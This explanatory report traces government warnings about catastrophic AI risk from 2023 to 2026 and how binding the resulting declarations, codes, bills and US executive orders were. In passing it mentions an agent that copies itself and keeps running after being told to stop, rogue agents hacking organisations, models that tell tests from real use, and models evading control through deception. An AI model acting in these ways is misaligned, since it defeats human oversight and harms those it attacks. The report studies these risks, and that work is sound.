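# Government warnings about catastrophic AI risk and the laws that followed, 2023 to 2026

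## How to tell a legal duty from a promise

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass casualties, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. Since 2023, presidents, prime ministers and ministers have publicly warned of it, and governments have issued pledges, summit declarations, executive orders, codes and statutes. Some of these texts require AI companies to act or face a fine, but many do not, even though their wording can be just as stern. Most of the texts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

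The three dangers leaders usually have in mind all appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments and ten AI companies signed in November 2026.

- CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A chatbot that coached a person with no laboratory training through making a pathogen would be a case of this danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.
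- In a cyberattack, someone might use a model to find and exploit a flaw in the software that runs a power grid. According to the same report, criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations, though not on that scale.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An example would be an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, mentions rogue agents that have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Those incidents fall well short of a lasting loss of control.

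### Seven kinds of instrument

The table lists the instruments from the least legal force to the most.

| Instrument | What it is | Force on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader's public statement | None |
| Declaration | A joint text that governments sign, sometimes with companies | None |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company or state | None that an authority can enforce as such |
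| Code of practice | A document that companies may sign to show how they meet a legal duty | The underlying duty binds them whether they sign or not |
| Executive order | A president's written instruction to the executive branch | Binds agencies; reaches companies through powers that the constitution or a statute already grants; a later president can revoke it |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Direct, once in force |
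| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | Binds states; usually reaches companies through domestic law |

A treaty ranks above a statute because it binds the state itself. But statutes matter most for companies, because a treaty normally doesn't affect a company until a legislature turns it into domestic law.

Promises can still change what companies do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by scoring 16 companies on the eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A company with good but secret security would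 score zero on that item, so the scores measure public proof of compliance more than compliance itself. The commitments have a similar weakness, because nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and let governments with different legal systems ask for the same things. But a company faces no penalty for ignoring such a measure or carrying out only part of it.

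### Five conditions for a binding obligation

A binding obligation is a duty in force that the law places on a named class of actors, with an authority able to impose a consequence for breaking it. This definition has five conditions, and a text must meet all of them.

1. It names a duty-holder, for instance "developers of models above a certain size".
2. It sets a specific duty, so that an outsider could tell whether the duty-holder has done it.
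3. It gives an authority, such as a regulator, a minister or a court, the power to enforce the duty.
4. It attaches a consequence to a breach, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a product.
5. It has entered into force. A bill has not, and a signed law may carry a start date years away.

Political theory supports the conditions on authority and consequence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adopts the scholar Mark Bovens's view that accountability requires information about conduct and a body that can demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI on this and other measures. The US regime for medical devices that contain AI gets the top mark for accountability, because the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device, require changes to its label or withdraw its authorization. Rost describes the voluntary commitments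 of frontier laboratories as the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one analyst's ratings, but it does not take fine judgment to see the difference between these two arrangements.

A duty also needs to be specific so that people can check whether it has been met. Wang and colleagues found the White House commitments often so vague that they had to write their own criteria before they could score any company.

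### Duties to disclose, assess, mitigate and stop

A legally binding duty may still require little. Duties on AI developers fall into four kinds. A duty to disclose requires a company to publish or report information, such as a model's capabilities and limits. A duty to assess requires it to look for dangers, for instance by hiring people to attack the model and expose its weaknesses (red-teaming). A duty to mitigate requires it to reduce the dangers it finds, for example by blocking requests for help with weapons. A duty to stop bars it from training or releasing a model, or requires it to shut one down.

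The differences matter most when a model turns out to be dangerous. A developer could publish an honest account of the danger, release the model anyway, and fully comply with a duty to disclose. A duty to assess is only as useful as the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. A duty to mitigate requires the developer to change something, though laws often let the developer judge how much is enough. Only a duty to stop overrides a developer's decision to release the model.

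### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models needs a way to pick them out. Governments and companies often use a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, training takes about two operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers) for every token, or word fragment, that the model processes. It takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

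training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover this model, but one with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not.

A threshold based on training computation is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the amount before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Computation also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The amount used has some connection with a model's ability, too. Bengio and colleagues find that more computing power in initial training continues to improve models.

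Compute is a crude measure of danger, though, because better algorithms or data can produce the same abilities from a smaller training run. Bengio and colleagues add that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A measure of initial training compute does not capture those gains. A small model trained on biological data could also be dangerous in that one field while falling far below any threshold meant for general-purpose systems. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, but not to show that the models below it are safe.

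### Sequence and cause

A warning may not have prompted the law that followed it, because the law may have been proposed first. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022, according to Blakes' *Federal government proposes new law*, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before the warnings of 2023. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act dates from 2021.

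A drafter's stated reason, or a clause added after the warning, is better evidence that a warning influenced a law or code. The Government of Canada's ministerial briefing note *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* traces the code to international concern that grew after ChatGPT's launch. In 2023 the government also proposed adding obligations for general-purpose systems to AIDA, a bill that was already a year old. A warning can therefore shape part of a law without being the reason the law exists.

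### Canada's code and Canada's bill

In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, wrote to the parliamentary committee studying AIDA. He called it "pivotal" to pass the bill at once and warned that delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years. He cited bias, lost trust and lost investment as harms, but did not mention mass death. Like a speech, the letter put no legal duty on any company, so it fails the first condition of the test.

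Canada had launched the voluntary code two months earlier, on 27 September. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) described it as a "critical bridge" to the day AIDA would take effect. The full text, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), addresses firms that develop or manage general-purpose generative systems, but only signatories commit to its measures. By early November 2023 it had 14 signatories, including the model developer Cohere and the software company BlackBerry.

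Some of the measures are fairly specific. Signatories agree to publish information on a system's capabilities and limitations (disclose), carry out red-teaming (assess) and create safeguards against malicious use (mitigate). No measure commits a firm to holding back a system or shutting one down. The code took effect at once, so it meets the condition on entry into force, and it partly passes on duty-holder and duty. It fails the other two conditions because no authority enforces it and signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. The text expressly leaves existing legal obligations unchanged. Despite its name, it is not a code of practice as the table defines the term, because no statutory duty stood behind it. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still listed it as a voluntary commitment in July 2026.

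AIDA was a different kind of text, and on paper it did well:

- Its duty-holders were businesses that designed, developed, made available or managed "high-impact" AI systems in international or interprovincial trade.
- They would have had to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output before making a system available, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The bill also had an element of a duty to stop, because it made it an offence to make available or use a system likely to cause serious harm.
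- The minister would have enforced the act with the support of a new AI and Data Commissioner.
- Fines ran up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, as Shibley Righton's *Canada Proposes Artificial Intelligence Legislation* sets out. Individuals could go to prison for some offences.

Of these, the duty was the weak point. The bill left "high-impact" for later regulations to define. To fix this, Champagne proposed amendments in November 2023 that listed seven uses: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would fit none of them. The proposed obligations for general-purpose systems were the part most likely to apply to a frontier developer.

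AIDA never came into force. The government had planned two years of consultation and drafting after the bill became law, so it could not have taken effect before 2025. The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to committee, where it still was when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the session and killed the bill. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) explains that a government that wants such a bill back has to reintroduce it and start again, with three readings in each house. Canada was left with only the voluntary code that was meant to serve until the law took effect.

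### Canada in 2026

Canadian ministers became much blunter in 2026. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said on 10 November that what was happening at the frontier was "a real concern". *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) reports that he described the problem as an AI that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else". Domestically, he cited privacy and deepfake legislation, a planned digital regulator and another C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on testing models. He also pointed out that nobody can release an AI medical device in Canada without approval. That rule is binding, but it does not cover frontier models as such.

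The government's main AI bill of the year, Bill C-34, deals with a different danger, the harm chatbots can do. It was introduced on 10 June (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026). The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, with measures against harmful content and protocols for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading international work on AI safety, Solomon pointed to the proposed chatbot rules (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

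Canada has mostly signed joint statements and agreements on frontier models. In September it was one of 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected any push to regulate (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In October it renewed a partnership between its safety institute and the British one, covering shared information and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The Paris declaration followed on 9 November.

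That declaration has firmer language than the 2023 code. Its signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", and Nichols reports that the companies agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong, a promise the code never contained. But the declaration relies on national authorities for its standards, and AIDA, the bill that would have given Canada an AI enforcer, had died. Nichols adds that it is not clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

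Prime Minister Mark Carney and Solomon also want a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing and releasing models and reporting incidents. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the world needed such a body very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The proposed board is based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and whose recommendations do not legally bind its members. A similar board could compare test results across borders, but any order to a company would still have to come from national law.

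## 2023: what leaders said and what companies promised

Several foreign leaders warned in 2023 that AI could cause mass death, though Canada's minister did not mention this when he pressed for AIDA. Three of those leaders cited the people who build AI. Two quoted the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May. The statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

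About 350 people had signed the AI extinction statement by the day of its release, as Zahn reported in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Professors at Chinese universities also signed. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

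The signatories did not ask for any particular law or policy, so politicians could easily quote the statement without accepting one. An earlier open letter had called for a pause in AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) noted that the new statement left the pause out. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously.

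### Five leaders and their requests

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, that terrorists, criminals or states could use the technology to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He cited AI's creators for the broader warning that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead".

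Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The atomic agency inspects nuclear sites, while the climate panel only assesses research, and he did not choose one of the three. He was more definite about weapons, asking states to agree by 2026 on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of the other four leaders asked for such a treaty, though his would have restricted only weapons, not the training or release of frontier models.

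Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the President of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She used the warning to argue for the AI Act, which had existed in draft since 2021, and asked legislators to adopt it as soon as possible. She said the Commission would work with companies so that they followed the Act's principles voluntarily before it took effect. She also proposed a global panel like the IPCC to study AI's risks and benefits.

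Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave the most detailed warning of the five. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, he said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help criminals carry out cyberattacks. He also said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He too quoted the extinction statement. The government published its own analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Sunak told listeners not to lose sleep over the extreme risks and acknowledged that some experts thought they would never materialise.

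Sunak then said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he offered a government AI Safety Institute to test models and an international panel of experts to report on the science.

Sunak's second reason has some force, because Canada's AIDA had shown how hard it was to define a dangerous system in advance. But it is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against all rules. A law could have required companies to let the government test their models, which would have produced some of the knowledge he said was missing. Sunak said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework". His answer was the institute, which relied on access that companies had chosen to give.

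Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined Sunak's summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of AI-designed bioweapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". She did not mention loss of control. She argued that other harms should also count as existential, such as an elderly patient losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or police wrongly imprisoning a father because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to cover this "full spectrum" of risk.

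Harris also disagreed with Sunak about when to regulate AI. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and public safety. She called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and asked for swift legislation. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 that week, and she said it would require developers to give the government their safety test results.

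China's president, Xi Jinping, had announced his own plan on 18 October at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and on countries to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. It also calls for testing based on a system's level of risk and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It does not mention extinction or biological weapons.

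These were all suggestions to other countries. Much of the text is about a different worry, that rich states will shut others out. China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and demanded equal rights for all countries to develop AI. In a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative to the General Assembly. Circulation gave the initiative a wider audience but did not make it legally binding.

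### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. He had said he wanted the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks, and twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to one, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

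The governments agreed that the most capable models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said people might misuse a model on purpose, or there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that a system acts in ways its makers did not want and cannot easily correct. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and did not use the word "extinction".

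The declaration obliged governments to do very little, and they could have kept to it without passing any AI law. They resolved to keep talking and cooperating and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies" in their own countries, though they accepted that those policies might differ with national circumstances and existing law. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" come up five times in about two pages.

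The declaration committed companies to even less. Governments affirmed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration identifies a class of companies, but it doesn't specify how much testing they must do and creates no authority or penalty, so it meets almost none of the criteria for a binding obligation.

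A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing. China, which had endorsed the general warning about catastrophic harm, was not in this group.

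### The White House commitments

Companies made the most specific promises of the year. In May, Biden and Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

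The table lists the commitments, the kind of duty each would be if it were law, and the average score Wang and colleagues later gave the 16 companies.

| Commitment | Kind of duty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts red-team new models | Assess | 35% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | Disclose | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Mitigate | 23% |
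| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Assess | 34% |
| Let users tell when audio or images are AI-generated | Disclose | 92% |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | Disclose | 64% |
| Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias | None | 55% |
| Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | None | 35% |

The first commitment comes closest to the leaders' warnings. Companies promised to give "significant attention" in their tests to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to control physical systems or copy itself. They did not promise to do anything in particular if a test went badly. The White House's introduction refers to a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments bars a company from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous.

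The July promises were also limited in scope. Those that referred to particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and every other model already released. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded every model at or below GPT-4's level, and probably specialised systems as well. A company that signed the pledge but never surpassed GPT-4 would not have had to red-team any of its models under it.

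That scope would have made little sense for the September group, few of which were competing to build the most powerful model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore covered any model stronger than the company's own current best. But the revision also weakened the testing promise. Companies now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with their contracts, so a confidentiality clause could limit what a company passed on.

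The White House called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In September the White House described them as a "bridge to government action", and Canada's government described its own code in similar terms that month. Biden said that managing the risk would take "new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

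### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a similar set of promises on 30 October. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for developers as voluntary guidance. Some of it repeats the White House text almost word for word, including a passage on how hacking skills might also be useful for defence. This overlap is good evidence that the American commitments shaped the international ones.

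The G7 added some dangers, including nuclear weapons, models that train other models, and single events that set off a chain reaction across a city or an industry. It also went further on release, stating that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. This is the closest the company promises of 2023 came to a duty to stop, but the code does not define "substantial" and provides no penalty. The G7 promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools later, with help from the OECD.

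### How far companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most complete check on any of these promises. They drew 30 questions from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers then independently scored all 16 companies, with a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

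Apple scored lowest, at 13%, partly because it signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, scored higher than every non-member.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The average was 22.9% in the study's results section but 17% in its abstract, because the two treat Palantir differently. Companies scored little better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Scores for red-teaming, which matters more for catastrophic risk, were also near the bottom. Only seven companies had published adequate evidence of any internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they tested for every danger on the list. They were also the only companies with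 evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The question about covering every danger uses the July wording even for the September signatories, who made a less strict promise. The 92% for marking AI-generated content includes eight companies that passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

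The larger problem is that the scoring relied on public evidence, when only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. But the scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An earlier inquiry by *MIT Technology Review*, which contacted the first seven signatories after a year and heard back from six, partly supports Wang and colleagues' findings. It too found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing and outside reporting.

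Neither inquiry shows that the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because the promises already suited how they worked. If so, companies with high scores might have done much the same without signing. Nobody withdrew the commitments when the new administration rescinded the executive order.

### The concerns of 2023

These are the concerns that leaders, governments and companies put on record in 2023, and against which later laws can be measured.

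- **Extinction.** The signatories of the May statement raised it, and von der Leyen and Sunak quoted them. Harris also spoke of threats to "the very existence of humanity".
- **CBRN weapons.** Sunak warned of chemical and biological weapons and Harris of biological ones. The White House commitments add radiological weapons, and the G7 code adds nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** Guterres, Sunak and Harris all warned of them, and the Bletchley governments named cybersecurity as one of their main worries.
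- **Loss of control.** Sunak described it outright. The Bletchley governments referred to "issues of control", and China asked that AI always remain under human control. The White House and the G7 wanted companies to test whether models could copy themselves.
- **Theft of model weights.** This appears in the White House commitments and the G7 code, but not in the five leaders' statements.
- **Autonomous and nuclear weapons.** Guterres wanted a treaty against the first and permanent human control over the second.
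- **Companies checking themselves.** Sunak did not want to rely on developers' own tests, and noted that competition pushed them to move fast. Harris warned that some would put profit first.
- **Present harms.** Harris gave bias, deepfakes and disinformation the same standing as threats to humanity as a whole. The Bletchley governments also listed bias, privacy and deceptive content among the issues to address.
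- **Unequal access.** China objected to barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, and the Bletchley governments spoke of bridging the digital divide.

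## The US executive order of October 2023 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Vice President Harris spoke in London. In July, AI companies had promised to test their models for dangers such as help with bioweapons. The order let the government demand the results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Most of the order, which the Federal Register (2023) published in full, consists of instructions to federal agencies. Several of them responded to the warnings of 2023:

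- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming.
- The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether a model's answers could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how AI could help someone make CBRN weapons, and to recommend rules for training, releasing and using the models concerned.
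- Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, had to assess every year how AI could expose it to attack.

None of this was binding on AI companies. Homeland Security could have recommended a ban on releasing certain models, but a recommendation has no legal force. Section 4.2 set the requirements for AI developers.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order does not specify which of those powers it uses. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal think tank, identifies the main one as section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

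Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". AGORA, a database of AI policies, reproduces the definition in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The definition covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model, presumably because someone might remove or bypass them.

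Companies had to report on three subjects:

- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned work on such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to say who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Test results.** They had to hand over the results of red-teaming and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

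Companies were meant to red-team their models under NIST's guidelines and report the results. Until those guidelines existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on bioweapons, software flaws, influence over "real or virtual events", and self-replication. These topics closely resemble the dangers listed in the White House commitments, which is good evidence that the voluntary promises shaped the legal duty. But the interim requirement covered only tests that a company had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with bioweapons had no result to report on that risk.

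All three were disclosure requirements, so they did not stop a company from releasing a model it had found to be dangerous. A company also had to describe how it secured its model weights, but the order set no minimum security standard.

Owners of large computing clusters separately had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. For this he relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and directed the Commerce Department only to propose regulations, so the order itself did not require cloud companies to report these customers.

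### The thresholds, with an example

The order set interim thresholds until Commerce defined its own. The reporting duties applied to:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- a cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

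Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company has to report. With half as much text the total would be 6 × 10²⁵, and the model would fall below the threshold.

A far smaller biology model can exceed the biological threshold. Training one with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DNA takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the computation in the first example. The lower threshold partly addresses the problem of small but dangerous specialised models.

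The cluster threshold was high. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, cites a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so a cluster would need about 50,000 of them to reach the threshold. Nvidia's figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, a cluster would need roughly twice as many chips. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run in about 35 days. A cluster half that size would take about 70 days and would not have to be reported, though the model would.

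### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, just inside the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House said in a fact sheet, held by the American Presidency Project, that the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports, especially of safety test results. The major developers and computing providers sent initial responses, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

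The public learned little else because the act generally bars the government from publishing what companies submit. Outsiders could not check what the companies had disclosed or what officials did with it.

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January survey a pilot. The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have worked as follows:

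1. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If the bureau found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
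4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second but no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided the rule by spreading a cluster over several sites. It also counted fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's initial training, as training, which would have captured some of the computation done after the initial stage.

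The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also said that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". This kept small firms out, but because the system was designed mainly for the next generation of models, the government would have learned little about those people were already using.

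Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November, and Commerce never issued a final version.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The executive order also tried to make it harder to turn a dangerous design into a real pathogen. Someone who got a pathogen's genetic sequence from an AI model might try to buy the pieces from the commercial suppliers that make custom DNA for laboratories. The order encouraged these suppliers to screen purchases by comparing each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is.

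Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen. Federal agencies that fund biological research then had to require researchers, as a condition of their grants, to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The order also directed Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test the screening.

This put financial pressure on suppliers to screen, since they risked losing customers who had federal grants. But it did not require them to screen, and buyers without federal money could still use suppliers that didn't. This part of the order placed no duty on AI developers.

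The science office published its framework in April 2024. In May 2025 Trump signed a separate executive order on the safety of biological research, which required officials to revise or replace the framework.

### Voluntary testing

Section 4.2 could give the government a company's own test results, but it did not let officials test models themselves. They got that access through memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the US AI Safety Institute announced on 29 August 2024. The government had set up the institute within NIST after the order. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

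This went further than the reporting duty in one respect, because government scientists no longer had to rely on the company's account of its own tests. But the announcement gave the institute no power to delay a release, and only two developers had signed.

Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 assigned AI testing duties to federal agencies, but developers could still refuse to take part. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), made the institute the main contact between the government and AI developers. The institute was to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a system's ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risks.

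### Which measures were binding

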